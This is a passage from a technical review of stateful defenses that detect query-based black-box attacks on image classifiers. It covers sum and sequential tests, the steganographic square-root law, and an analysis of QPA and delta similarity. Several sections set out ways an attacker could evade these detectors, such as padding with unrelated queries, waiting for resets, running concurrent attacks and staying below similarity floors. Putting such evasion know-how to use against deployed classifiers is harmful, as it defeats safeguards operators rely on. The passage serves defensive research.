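The mean distance to 50 neighbors is a borderline case. It combines evidence, since fifty moderately close neighbors can trigger detection even if none of them would trigger a nearest-match rule. But it never combines evidence from more than 50 neighbors. An attacker whose queries keep the mean just above the threshold can continue indefinitely, because the thousandth query is tested the same way as the fifty-first.

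### The argument in four premises

The case for sequence-level signals depends on four claims:

1. An attacker who learns from the model's answers must send queries that depend on earlier ones.
2. Some of that dependence survives when the attacker keeps each query under the per-query threshold.
3. Ordinary traffic lacks this dependence.
4. Removing it costs the attacker more than the attack can bear.

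The first claim holds because the attacker uses the answers to earlier queries to choose later ones, a link that Lee and colleagues emphasize. Frames from a surveillance camera may be nearly identical, but the classifier's last answer does not affect which frame comes next. The claim does not cover an attacker who builds the adversarial example on another model, and it is of little use when an attack succeeds within a few queries.

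Whether dependence remains below the threshold has to be tested, but OARS gives a reason to expect that it does. The attacker adds only as much noise as it needs to get past the defense, so the accepted queries tend to lie just under the threshold.

The third claim, that the queries behind an attack can be distinguished from those of benign use, was Chen, Carlini and Wagner's central hypothesis in 2019. Whether it holds depends on the service. People who upload unrelated photographs produce few similar queries, but a video feed produces thousands. It also depends on the signal, because camera frames can be similar without showing the serial correlation that Lee and colleagues look for.

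The fourth claim is the hardest to establish. An attacker can weaken the dependence by adding more noise, inserting unrelated queries, or spreading the attack over a longer time. Hooda and colleagues showed that noise makes gradient estimates less useful, but their limits on detection apply to single comparisons, so they don't establish how much noise would hide a whole run. The statistics of sums give part of the answer by showing how weak the evidence in each query must be to hide the run.

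### How evidence accumulates

Suppose the operator rescales the scores so that ordinary queries average 0, with standard deviation $s$. Suppose also that attack queries have the same standard deviation but a slightly higher average, $d$, and that the scores are independent, meaning that one score gives no information about the others.

After $n$ queries, an attacker's total is $nd$ on average. Its standard deviation is only $s\sqrt n$ because the random fluctuations partly cancel, so the shift grows faster than the noise.

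To limit false alarms, the operator sets the limit on the total at $z_1 s\sqrt n$, where $z_1$ is the point on the standard normal curve that ordinary totals exceed at the chosen false-alarm rate. To catch most attacks, the average attack total must lie another $z_2 s\sqrt n$ above that limit, where $z_2$ plays the same role for the miss rate. Setting $nd = (z_1+z_2)s\sqrt n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

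As an example, let $s = 1$ and let the per-query threshold be 3.09, which ordinary scores exceed 0.1% of the time. The attacker's scores average 0.3, so about one in 380 exceeds the threshold. The attacker redraws those queries, so no accepted query exceeds the threshold and a per-query check never flags the attacker.

A test can instead sum the scores, with the same 0.1% false-alarm rate for the total. That rate gives $z_1 = 3.09$, and catching 90% of attacks gives $z_2 = 1.28$, so the test needs $(4.37/0.3)^2$, or about 213 queries. Redrawing trims the highest scores and lowers the attacker's average to 0.292, and accounting for this raises the number to about 223.

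Both false-alarm rates are 0.1%, but one is per query and the other is per run of 213 queries. The per-query check would therefore reject at least one query from 19% of ordinary users who send 213, and from 43% of attackers who send that many without redrawing. The sum would wrongly flag only 0.1% of those ordinary users, and it catches nine attacks in ten.

Halving the shift quadruples the number of queries needed. A shift of 0.15 takes about 850 queries, and a shift of 0.05 takes about 7,650. An OARS attacker whose scores cluster just below the threshold can be caught in only five queries if those scores average 2.

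With OARS, NES needed about 1,540 queries to beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10. A sum test could catch an attack of that length at these error rates if the shift were at least 0.11. SurFree needed only 145 queries, so the shift would have to be at least 0.36. A shorter attack gives the defense less evidence to add up, so each query must provide a stronger signal.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from one run in a thousand to one in a million raises $z_1$ to 4.75, and the example then needs 405 queries instead of 213, less than twice as many. A nearest-match defense can't lower its rate this way, because a longer run doesn't separate its scores. Rates this low depend on the extreme tail of the distribution, and real similarity scores may not follow a normal curve, so the operator would have to check the limit against recorded traffic.

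Letting the run grow matters as much as adding the scores. Dividing the limit on the total by $n$ gives a limit on the average score, which falls from 0.44 after 50 queries to 0.21 after 213 and 0.10 after 1,000. If the operator kept the limit on the average at 0.44, an attacker averaging 0.3 would become less likely to exceed it over time. A fixed window has a similar weakness, because a sum over the last 50 scores reaches the example's error rates only for shifts of 0.62 or more, and a sum over the last 256 only for shifts of 0.27 or more.

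### Testing while the queries arrive

The formula assumes that the operator chooses $n$ in advance and tests once. In practice, the operator doesn't know when an attack will begin or how long it will last. If the operator compared the total with the limit $3.09\,s\sqrt n$ after every query, random fluctuations would have many chances to cross it. An ordinary user's total would be certain to cross the limit eventually if the run continued forever. Statisticians developed sequential tests for this kind of problem.

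Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running comparison of two hypotheses. After each query, the defense adds the logarithm of how much more probable the new score is under attack than under ordinary use. For the normal scores above, the running total is

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{d}{s^2}\left(r_t-\frac d2\right)$$

Scores above $d/2$ raise the total, and scores below $d/2$ lower it. The defense declares an attack if $\Lambda_n$ reaches an upper limit and ordinary use if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise it waits for the next query. Wald showed that the limits depend only on the desired error rates. For 0.1% false alarms and 10% misses, they are approximately $\ln(0.9/0.001) = 6.8$ and $\ln(0.1/0.999) = -2.3$.

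When an attack is under way with a shift of 0.3, this test takes about 131 queries on average to reach a decision, compared with 213 for the fixed-length test. It clears an ordinary user after about 51 queries on average. These averages don't include the small amount by which the total overshoots a limit, and some runs take much longer.

The ability to clear a user is also a weakness. An attacker could send ordinary photographs until the test declares the account harmless, and then begin. E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, published in 1954 for industrial quality control, avoids this by never clearing anyone. It updates

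$$C_t=\max\left(0,\; C_{t-1}+r_t-\frac d2\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. During ordinary use, the score keeps drifting back to zero. It cannot go below zero, so a long innocent history gives the attacker no credit to spend later. When an attack begins, the score starts to climb.

An operator sets $h$ by choosing how often false alarms may occur in continuous ordinary traffic. One false alarm per 213,000 queries corresponds to the earlier rate of one in a thousand runs of 213 queries. By a standard approximation, this requires an $h$ of about 29 when $s = 1$ and $d = 0.3$. The alarm then comes, on average, about 180 queries after the attack starts, regardless of when it starts.

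Both tests require the operator to choose a value of $d$ to look for. They still work if the attacker's real shift is somewhat different, but less efficiently. The three designs at the far end of the scale use other statistics, so these delays are calculated from the simplified model, not measured in real attacks.

### The square-root law

The accumulation formula also gives the largest shift an attacker can hide in a run of a given length. Two older fields study this problem. In covert communication, a sender transmits over a noisy channel and tries to keep an observer, called the warden, from detecting that anything is being sent. In steganography, the sender hides a message in an innocent-looking file such as a photograph, and the warden tries to detect it, which is called steganalysis.

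Their central result is the square-root law. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) gives a version in which a sender who uses a channel $n$ times can transmit a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt n$ while the warden's false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least $1-\varepsilon$. Blind guessing gives rates that add up to 1, so when $\varepsilon$ is small, observing the channel hardly helps the warden.

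For the normal scores used above, the lowest possible sum of the two rates is $2\Phi(-\sqrt n\,d/2s)$, with $\Phi$ as before. Keeping it at 0.9 or more requires

$$d \le \frac{0.25\,s}{\sqrt n}$$

The hidden total, $nd$, can therefore be at most $0.25\,s\sqrt n$. With $s = 1$, this is about 8 over 1,000 queries and 25 over 10,000. The total can grow without limit as queries are added, but the amount per query shrinks toward zero. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the equivalent rule that a cover four times as large can hold a message only twice as long at the same risk of detection. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) likewise describes such a channel as having zero capacity, because the message length per use tends to zero.

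The closest parallel to a stateful defense is pooled steganalysis, in which the warden combines weak evidence from many files. Ker, in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2007), considered a suspect with a hard disk full of pictures, some of which may hide parts of a message. Existing detectors made too many errors for the warden to reach a verdict by testing each picture separately. With the detector and photographs Ker used, a threshold that caught half of the pictures filled to capacity with hidden data still flagged about 0.02% of the pictures with none.

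Ker used a collection of 14,000 photographs to test several ways of pooling evidence, varying the number of pictures and the share of their total capacity that the message filled. Detection was poor with 10 pictures filled to 1% on average, 100 filled to 0.3%, and 1,000 filled to 0.1%. The number of pictures times the square of the filled share is about 0.001 in all three cases, as a square-root law would predict. Reliability improved rapidly as the number of pictures rose above these levels. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) later tested three hiding methods against four detectors on single images of different sizes and found close agreement with the law.

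Ker also asked whether the sender should spread the message thinly or concentrate it in a few pictures. The choice makes no difference if the warden averages the scores, because only the total matters. If the warden just counts positive scores, the sender does better to concentrate the message, because a very high score adds no more to the count than a slightly positive one. A per-query threshold stops a black-box attacker from concentrating the attack in a few queries, and a sum of scores across queries penalizes spreading it thinly, so the two checks work better together than either does alone.

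The law has exceptions. It applies to imperfect hiding, as Ker (2017) notes in *The square root law of steganography*. A sender who can reproduce the statistics of innocent files exactly can hide a message whose length grows in proportion to the cover's. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models with such linear growth and advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt". *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) gives another exception, in which the sender hides information in the timing of a queue and shares a long enough secret key with the receiver. For black-box attacks, the equivalent would be an attacker whose queries have exactly the same distribution as ordinary ones. The shift would then be zero, and no number of queries would expose the attacker.

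A less perfect attacker can still exploit the law by padding the attack with unrelated queries. Suppose 1,540 attack queries have an average shift of 0.3, for a total shift of 462. The attacker has a 90% chance of escaping a sum test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate if the total shift is no more than $1.81\sqrt n$. Meeting that limit takes about 65,000 queries in all, 42 times the original number, which would cost less than $100 at $1 to $1.50 per thousand.

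An attacker who only wants to avoid a ban doesn't need to meet the stricter standard of covert communication, which would take about 3.4 million queries. A plain sum over everything an account sends is therefore easy to defeat. The fourth premise is more likely to hold if the defense can discard the padding and add up only the attack queries.

### Where independence matters

The formula, the average delays of the sequential tests and Ker's analysis all assume that scores are independent. Attack queries depend on one another, by the first premise, so their scores may be correlated. If they are, the detector catches some attacks later than the formula predicts and others sooner. Correlation among the scores of ordinary queries is more serious, because it causes false alarms.

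Suppose each ordinary score has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step. The fluctuations then cancel less well, and the variance of the total over many queries is three times as large as it would be for independent scores. If the operator ignores this, the false-alarm rate in the 213-query example is about 3.7% instead of 0.1%. The operator can correct for it by raising the limit and waiting longer. If attack scores are correlated in the same way, the test needs about 640 queries.

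Correlation that does not fade is much worse. All the scores from one user might be slightly high because the images come from the same camera or have the same background. If every pair of scores in a run has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$ns^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

For large $n$, the standard deviation then grows in proportion to $n$, just as the shift does, so further queries stop improving detection. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the false-alarm rate in the example to 4%. If the limit were raised to restore the 0.1% rate, the test would catch fewer than half of attacks with a shift of 0.3, however many queries they used.

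Ker found a related problem with the detector's average error. On the main collection of photographs, the detector overestimated the hidden share by only 0.00018. On some other kinds of image, such as color pictures that had never been compressed, the error was 0.005 or more. An error that size hardly matters for one picture, but over a large collection it looks exactly like a small message in every file, and it caused a very large number of false positives in the pooled detectors.

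The same would happen to a stateful defense if a user's ordinary scores averaged 0.05 instead of 0. The false-alarm rate would rise from 0.9% after 213 queries to 90% after about 7,650, because the sum would detect a real difference between users that isn't an attack.

Unusually large scores can also slow the accumulation of evidence. Ker's detector produced errors so extreme that the best-fitting distribution had infinite variance. For that distribution, halving the hidden share would multiply the required number of pictures by about six instead of four. A similarity score defined as the fraction of matching hashes avoids this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

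Ker suggests either measuring the bias on images of the right type and removing it, or raising the limit to allow for the largest plausible bias, though the higher limit makes small messages undetectable. An operator of a stateful defense faces the same choice. A limit set from whole runs of real traffic would account for the correlations that ordinary users produce. Shuffling the images breaks up those correlations, so a false positive rate measured on randomly ordered test images gives little information about how a sum test would behave on a customer's video feed.

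## Adding up similarity across linked queries

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links each query to the earlier query it most resembles and adds up similarity separately for each group of linked queries, whoever sent them. This can keep most of the unrelated photographs an attacker sends as padding out of the attack's total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who designed QPA, tested it against the OARS attack. OARS succeeded in about 4% of attempts on average against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA.

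### How queries form groups

QPA uses PIHA's feature extractor for color images and Blacklight's for MNIST, a set of grayscale handwritten digits. Both extractors turn an image into a fixed number of hashes. The similarity of two queries is the share of hashes they have in common.

Before the service opens, the operator loads about 1,000 ordinary images as unlinked entries. Later ordinary queries can then match one of these images instead of one another, so they are less likely to gather in a single group. QPA sets the link floor $T$, the lowest similarity at which it links two queries, to the 90th percentile of the similarities among these images.

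When a new query arrives, QPA finds the most similar earlier query. If their similarity reaches $T$, QPA links the two and records the similarity as the link's weight. Otherwise, the new query starts its own group.

The percentile probably refers to each image's best match. If it covered all pairs, a tenth of random pairs would exceed the floor, and a new query compared with 1,000 stored images would almost always have a link. But in one test by Li, Zhang and colleagues, 84% of ordinary queries had none.

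Each query links to at most one earlier query, so every group is a tree, and a group of $n$ queries has $n-1$ links and no loops. Two groups in the live graph also never merge, because a new query cannot link to both.

Attacks give these trees a recognizable shape. To estimate the gradient, the attacker sends copies of an image with independent noise added to each. In an image with thousands of pixel values, two such copies are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the original. If the attacker has also sent the original, the copies therefore tend to link to it, forming a star. The attacker then takes a step, and a new star forms around the next working image. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern as spreading and advancing. Ordinary queries that link don't form this regular pattern.

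### From a group's score to a decision

The score of a group $G$ is the sum of its link weights:

$$S(G)=\sum_{e\in G} w_e$$

Suppose a nearest-match defense rejects queries with a similarity above 0.5, and an attacker sends 40 queries, each after the first linked to its closest predecessor at 0.4. The defense rejects none of them. In QPA, the 39 links add up to a score of 15.6, while two ordinary photographs linked at 0.4 score only 0.4. A defense that averaged the link weights could not distinguish the two groups, because the mean is 0.4 in both. If the attacker continued to 80 queries, the sum would reach 31.6 and the mean would still be 0.4.

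Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the sum over the mean because OARS still needs many queries, even though it reduces the similarity of each one and so brings the mean closer to that of ordinary traffic. They did not test a version of QPA that uses the mean.

Because every weight lies between the floor and 1, the sum depends heavily on how many queries a group contains. If the attacker in the example reduced each weight from 0.4 to 0.3, the score would fall by a quarter, but doubling the number of queries would more than offset this. A large group of ordinary queries also gets a high score, since no link can have a negative weight. QPA must therefore also check what kind of group it has found.

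It first looks for unusually high scores with Grubbs's test, a standard statistical test for outliers. With $N$ groups, the test computes

$$G_{test}=\frac{S_{max}-\bar S}{s},\qquad G_{crit}=\frac{N-1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{t^2}{N-2+t^2}}$$

Here $S_{max}$ is the highest score, $\bar S$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. $t$ is the upper $\alpha/N$ critical value of a $t$-distribution with $N-2$ degrees of freedom, and QPA uses $\alpha = 0.01$. The highest score is an outlier if $G_{test}$ exceeds $G_{crit}$. Li, Zhang and colleagues print this inequality backwards, which would flag the highest score only when it was not an outlier. QPA then removes the outlier and repeats the test until it finds no more.

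With 20 groups, the critical value is 2.88. If 19 groups score 0 and the attack scores 15.6, $G_{test}$ is 4.25, so the test flags the attack. But $G_{test}$ would also be 4.25 if the highest score were 0.4, from a single pair of similar photographs. This is because the test measures how far a score stands out in standard deviations, and the outlier itself produces nearly all of that deviation. Grubbs's test assumes normally distributed scores, but most ordinary groups here score exactly zero, so it will flag many innocent groups.

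The second check is a graph neural network, a classifier that takes a network of points and links as input. It examines only trees of more than 15 queries, because smaller ones have too little structure. Standard graph neural networks use information about the points, but QPA's similarities describe the links. QPA therefore converts each tree into its line graph, in which every link becomes a point and two points are connected if the original links shared a query. A star of 20 noisy copies becomes 20 points that are all connected to one another, with 190 connections, while a chain of 20 links becomes a chain of 20 points with 19 connections.

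If the network also classifies the group as an attack, QPA rejects queries that belong to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each image set on groups of ordinary queries and five sequences from each of the six attack algorithms in their study. Each network therefore learned the shapes of the same attacks it later had to detect. An attack that built a different kind of tree would be a harder test.

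### Comparing the rules with the same hashes

The first tests used six unmodified attacks on four image sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces). Each pairing of attack and image set used 100 images, and attack queries made up 1% of a stream of up to 50,000 queries. QPA flagged 96% of attack queries on average, compared with 71% for Blacklight and 77% for PIHA.

QPA uses existing hashes, so some of these results compare its method with a nearest-match rule on the same image features. The table shows the share of attack queries each method flagged in the nine cases where the two differed by more than 15 percentage points. QPA flagged more in eight of them.

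| Images | Attack | Source of the hashes | Nearest match | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SurFree | Blacklight | 3% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SurFree | PIHA | 6% | 99% |
| CelebA-HQ | SurFree | PIHA | 14% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SurFree | PIHA | 53% | 81% |
| ImageNet | Boundary | PIHA | 35% | 99% |
| MNIST | Boundary | Blacklight | 60% | 99% |
| CelebA-HQ | Boundary | PIHA | 69% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | PIHA | 75% | 94% |
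| CIFAR-10 | QEBA | PIHA | 97% | 76% |

PIHA's hashes evidently contained enough information to detect SurFree on ImageNet, but the nearest-match rule used little of it. On CIFAR-10, however, the nearest-match rule caught 97% of the queries from both QEBA and HopSkipJump, while QPA caught 76% of QEBA's and 89% of HopSkipJump's.

QPA had the lowest false positive rate on the three color image sets, averaging 0.04%, compared with 0.08% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA. Blacklight's published overall average is much higher, at 0.77%, mainly because of a single result of 13% on MNIST. A service handling 300 million images a day, the load cited earlier for Facebook, would still wrongly reject 120,000 of them at a rate of 0.04%.

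QPA raises its first alarm after about 20 attack queries on average, compared with about 5 for the other two defenses. Most of this delay comes from its requirement that a group contain more than 15 queries. The average was between 18 and 23 queries for most attacks, but it was 45 for SurFree on CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of the 167 queries that SurFree needs against an undefended classifier.

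Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the minimum of 15 after testing several values with HopSkipJump, running each setting 20 times. A higher minimum made alarms more reliable because the network had more structure to examine, but too high a minimum made it miss small attack groups. Fifteen gave the best balance across the four image sets used for their main results, so an operator with different traffic would need to tune the minimum again.

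### Results against OARS

In the adaptive tests, the attacker could see whether QPA accepted or rejected each query, which is the information OARS needs. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks.

| Image set | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60% | not tested | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 85% | 8% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 85% | 0% |
| CelebA-HQ | 90% | 93% | 3% |
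| Published average | 77.63% | 87.72% | 4.08% |

None of the six attacks succeeded against QPA on any ImageNet image. The highest success rates were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that these attacks find some adversarial examples within ten queries, before QPA has a group large enough to examine. Most failed attacks ended early because they could not find a direction and step size that QPA would accept.

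The Blacklight and PIHA figures for the color image sets are almost certainly reused from earlier work. All 36 match the figures Feng and colleagues published a year earlier, to the percentage point. Both teams describe testing 100 randomly chosen images, so two separate runs would be very unlikely to agree on all 36.

The stated settings also differ. Feng and colleagues ran PIHA with a threshold equivalent to 95% similarity, while the QPA study reports lowering it to 80%, which would make PIHA reject more queries. The two studies also describe different versions of Square: one limits the largest pixel change, and the other limits the Euclidean distance. Only the six MNIST results for Blacklight have no counterpart in the earlier study.

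This makes the comparison less exact, but it can hardly explain a difference of about 80 percentage points. A stricter threshold might have improved PIHA's results, though tightening Blacklight's threshold did not stop OARS.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried query blinding, which succeeded in 0.29% of attempts against QPA and nearly 8% against each of the other defenses. These baseline figures differ from the earlier ones. For example, Boundary Attack with blinding succeeded against Blacklight on 96% of the faces, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported no successes, possibly because their trials stopped at the first rejection.

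### An attack that passed every individual check

Average success rates don't show whether it was the combined score that stopped an attack. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore followed the OARS version of NES on a single ImageNet image against each of the three defenses and recorded every query's similarity to its nearest match.

The attack succeeded after 3,075 queries against Blacklight, 97.4% of which passed, and after 2,839 queries against PIHA, 98.7% of which passed. Blacklight therefore rejected about 80 queries and PIHA about 38, which the attacker could replace with new random draws.

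Against QPA, the attack stopped after 614 attempts because it could not find a usable direction. Each query's individual similarity was below the detection threshold, so a nearest-match rule with that threshold would have flagged none of them. But the queries' score as a group kept rising as the attack continued, and QPA flagged the group.

This is direct evidence for the second premise, that queries remain partly dependent on each other even when each one stays under the per-query threshold, but it comes from one image and one attack. The same study also plots group scores for the first 500 queries of all six OARS attacks, again using one ImageNet image per attack. The scores rose in every attack and were orders of magnitude higher than those of ordinary queries, which gives the premise some broader support.

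OARS failed partly because of how it searches for a safe amount of noise. With the default settings for NES on ImageNet, the attacker tries ten noise levels, sending 20 queries at each, and looks for the lowest level at which the defense rejects no more than 5% of them. This search relies on a noise level that is safe for one batch also being safe for the next. That is roughly true of a nearest-match rule, but whether QPA rejects a query depends on how many linked queries it has already received. It accepts the first 15 or so at any noise level. Once it flags the group, it rejects further members even if each is only moderately similar to its closest match.

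The attacker then has no stable threshold to learn except the point at which new queries stop linking to the group. A search for the noise level takes 200 queries and a search for the step size takes another 200, so one search of each kind would account for about two-thirds of the 614 attempts.

### What the floor and the classifier contribute

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested how much QPA depends on the link floor and the graph classifier by removing each in turn, with 100 runs per setting. In the table, precision is the share of flagged queries that belong to an attack, and recall is the share of attack queries that QPA flags.

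| Version | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | about 0.98 | about 0.98 | 0% |
| Without the link floor | 0.29 | 0.56 | 1.31% |
| Without the graph classifier | 0.37 | 0.86 | 5.29% |

Without the floor, every query links to something, so ordinary photographs can join an attack's group and attack queries can scatter among ordinary ones. Detection failed completely on ImageNet, which the table's averages exclude.

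Without the classifier, QPA still caught most attack queries, but more than 60% of the queries it flagged were benign. The false positive rate reached 9.26% on CIFAR-10. A high rate is expected from Grubbs's test when most ordinary groups score zero. The rate averaged 5.29% across the four image sets, which at Facebook's volume would mean almost 16 million wrongly rejected images a day.

The sum therefore finds most attacks, but the defense also needs the tree's shape to separate them from ordinary groups. The third premise requires ordinary traffic to lack the pattern the defense looks for, and a high total alone is not specific enough to meet that requirement, at least with this outlier test. A fixed limit learned from ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

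These tests used HopSkipJump without OARS, so they do not show which component matters most against an adaptive attacker. They also omit a version with the floor and the classifier but no score, in which the classifier would examine every group of more than 15 queries. Comparing against that version would show whether adding up the weights helps beyond counting the queries and checking the tree's shape.

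### Several attacks at once

Grubbs's test compares the highest score with all the others, so several attacks running at the same time can hide one another. Suppose $k$ of the $N$ groups are attacks with equal scores, and the rest score zero. Then

$$G_{test}=\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-k}{k}}$$

With 20 groups, the test statistic is 4.25 for one attack, 2.92 for two and 2.32 for three. The critical value is 2.88, so the test would catch two equal attacks but miss three equal ones, however high their scores. The extra attacks raise both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes each attack look less unusual.

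QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory. If the test covered only those groups, an attacker could try to evade it by rotating among three images, one query at a time, so that the three attacks hide each other. With 1,000 groups, this would take more than 50 attacks of equal length. Attacks of very different lengths hide each other less well, because the test can remove the largest group and then look for the next.

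An operator could avoid the problem by comparing every group with a fixed limit, as in the sum tests described earlier. One attack would then not affect the verdict on another. The operator would have to set the limit using ordinary traffic recorded when few attacks were running.

### Speed and storage

In these tests, QPA processed 7.67 times as many queries per second as Blacklight and 2.25 times as many as PIHA, although it does more work than either. It took an average of 1.9 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 14.5 on ImageNet, on a 128-core server with 488 gigabytes of memory.

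QPA is fast because it searches fewer stored queries when a new one arrives. After each round of analysis, it keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and moves the rest to disk. Without this, throughput was 3.81 times lower, which would make QPA slower than PIHA on average, though still faster than Blacklight. A nearest-match defense could perhaps gain some of the same speed by moving old queries to disk, but it has no group scores for choosing which ones to keep in memory.

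A small live store also limits accidental links. If an ordinary image has a 10% chance of finding a match above the floor among 1,000 stored images, the chance rises to about 65% among 10,000, assuming independent matches. An operator who kept every image in memory would have to raise the floor as the store grew.

Moving groups to disk could separate the parts of a slow attack, so QPA also analyzes the stored groups in the background. It connects entries on disk to their closest neighbors there, which lets it combine evidence from different periods. Storage grows only in proportion to the number of queries, since each query adds at most one link. The system still clears its records every 24 hours, though, and an attacker can exploit this by waiting for a reset.

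### What it takes to stay below the link floor

The link floor is a threshold on the similarity of two queries. If an attacker keeps the best match of every query below $T$, the queries never link, and each group has a score of zero. QPA therefore still has the kind of limit that OARS exploits, but at a much lower similarity.

A false link in QPA does much less harm than a false rejection because it only adds a small amount to a group's score. Blacklight's default threshold wrongly rejected about 0.2% of the ordinary images that Feng and colleagues tested, while QPA's floor allows roughly 10% of ordinary images to link, some 50 times as many. The trade-off described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* also applies to the floor, but QPA can accept an error rate there that would make a nearest-match defense unusable.

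Many accidental links can be harmless because they rarely form large groups. Suppose 16% of ordinary queries link to an earlier one, as in the test mentioned above, and each of these links goes to a random earlier query. In the long run, only about one group in 73,000 would contain more than 15 queries. Large ordinary groups will be more common than this with real images, because some images resemble many others and the links aren't random.

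To stay below the floor, an attacker would have to add so much noise that copies of the same image look no more alike than most unrelated photographs do. The answers would then cover a wide region around the image, and their average may point in the wrong direction for the small change the attacker is allowed to make.

The perturbation limit also limits how much an attacker gains from taking larger steps. If no pixel value may differ from the original by more than 0.05, any two images within that limit differ by at most 0.1 at each pixel. The attacker can query more distant images to gather information, but candidates for the final adversarial example must stay close together. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to check very few candidates or disguise each one.

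Li, Zhang and colleagues say that larger steps make attacks less successful and cannot remove all similarity between queries, but they do not report success rates for an attack designed to stay below the floor. Their OARS results are indirect evidence. On ImageNet, the default search for NES can raise the noise to a standard deviation of 0.5, half the range of pixel values, and the attack never succeeded against QPA. But Feng and colleagues chose the search limits and procedure for attacks on nearest-match defenses, and an attacker who knew about the link floor could search for it directly.

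That attacker might also reduce the measured similarity without making the images much less alike. Lee and colleagues distinguish the distance a defense is meant to measure from the faster approximation it computes. They define the intended distance as the smallest difference between any part of one image and any part of the other. The approximation compares only a sample of the parts, so it can miss the ones that match.

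If an image has $N$ parts, $r$ of them are in the sample, and $a$ closely match the other image, they approximate the chance of missing every match as

$$\left(\frac{N-r}{N}\right)^a$$

Blacklight keeps 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,053 parts. A random sample of that size would miss every matching part 19% of the time if 100 parts match, and 85% of the time if only 10 do. Blacklight doesn't choose its parts independently for each image, so these percentages are not its actual miss rates. But they show why the small distortions that evaded Blacklight could also break links between queries. Lee and colleagues propose hiding the random choices used in the comparison so that the attacker can't tell which distortions will work. Like QPA, their defense adds a second check to remove false positives, which allows a lower similarity threshold.

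An attacker could also allow some links but keep every group too small for the classifier. Groups in the live graph never merge, and a query below the similarity floor starts a new one. About 14 noisy copies could then link to that query before the group became large enough to examine. NES needs about 14,300 queries on ImageNet without a defense, so the attack would need more than 950 groups. Each group would need a starting image that looked unrelated to everything in the store but still gave useful information about the image under attack. The photographic borders that Ali and colleagues used against AdvQDet could supply such images, although random cropping removed most of their advantage in that attack. QPA's background analysis could also reconnect the groups if their images remained similar enough to link on disk.

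## Patterns in how queries and answers change

QPA can only add up evidence from queries similar enough to link. The defenses by Park et al. and Lee et al. look for patterns that can remain when the queries are less similar.

### The angle between successive changes

Take three consecutive queries $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The change from the first to the second is $\delta_1 = x_2 - x_1$, and the next change is $\delta_2 = x_3 - x_2$. Park and colleagues define *delta similarity* as the cosine of the angle between these changes:

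$$DS = \frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_2}{\|\delta_1\|\,\|\delta_2\|}$$

It is 1 if both changes point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

An attacker estimating a gradient with HopSkipJump might send the queries $x+\epsilon u_1$, $x+\epsilon u_2$ and $x+\epsilon u_3$, where $x$ is the current image, $\epsilon$ is the noise strength and each $u_i$ is an independent noise pattern. Subtracting each query from the next cancels the image and leaves the changes $\delta_1=\epsilon(u_2-u_1)$ and $\delta_2=\epsilon(u_3-u_2)$.

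Independent noise patterns with thousands of values have almost exactly the same length, $L$, and are almost exactly at right angles to one another. For patterns of $d$ random values, each +1 or −1, the cosine between two of them exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln d/d}$ in size with a probability of at most $2/d$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this means the cosine is below 0.072 in at least 99.9% of cases. Treating the products of different patterns as zero gives

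$$\delta_1\cdot\delta_2=\epsilon^2(u_2\cdot u_3-u_2\cdot u_2-u_1\cdot u_3+u_1\cdot u_2)\approx-\epsilon^2L^2$$

Each change has length $\sqrt2\,\epsilon L$, so the cosine is −0.5. The three queries are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and going from one side to the next means turning through 120 degrees.

NES sends its queries in pairs, $x+\epsilon u$ and $x-\epsilon u$. For the consecutive queries $x+\epsilon u_1$, $x-\epsilon u_1$ and $x+\epsilon u_2$, the changes from one query to the next are $-2\epsilon u_1$ and $\epsilon(u_1+u_2)$. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal and have length $L$, the dot product of these changes is $-2\epsilon^2L^2$ and their lengths are $2\epsilon L$ and $\sqrt2\,\epsilon L$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $-1/\sqrt2 \approx -0.7071$. The three consecutive queries starting at $x-\epsilon u_1$ give the same value.

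All the queries in a binary search lie on a single line, so the cosine is 1 when the search continues in the same direction and −1 when it turns back. HopSkipJump uses about 96% of its queries for gradient estimation and almost all the rest for binary search, so most of its cosines are close to −0.5, with a few at 1 and −1.

Ordinary images also average about −0.5, as expected, because unrelated photographs are independent of one another too. Park and colleagues measured a mean of −0.494 on CIFAR-10. The standard deviation for ordinary images was much larger, at 0.385, than for Gaussian noise, where it should be about $0.75/\sqrt d$, or 0.0135 on CIFAR-10.

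About 95% of the values from a batch of noisy copies should therefore lie within 0.027 of −0.5. If ordinary values follow a normal curve with the measured mean and spread, only about 6% of them fall in that range. A single value near −0.5 is weak evidence of an attack, but out of 256 values, about 243 would fall in this range during an attack, compared with about 14 in ordinary traffic.

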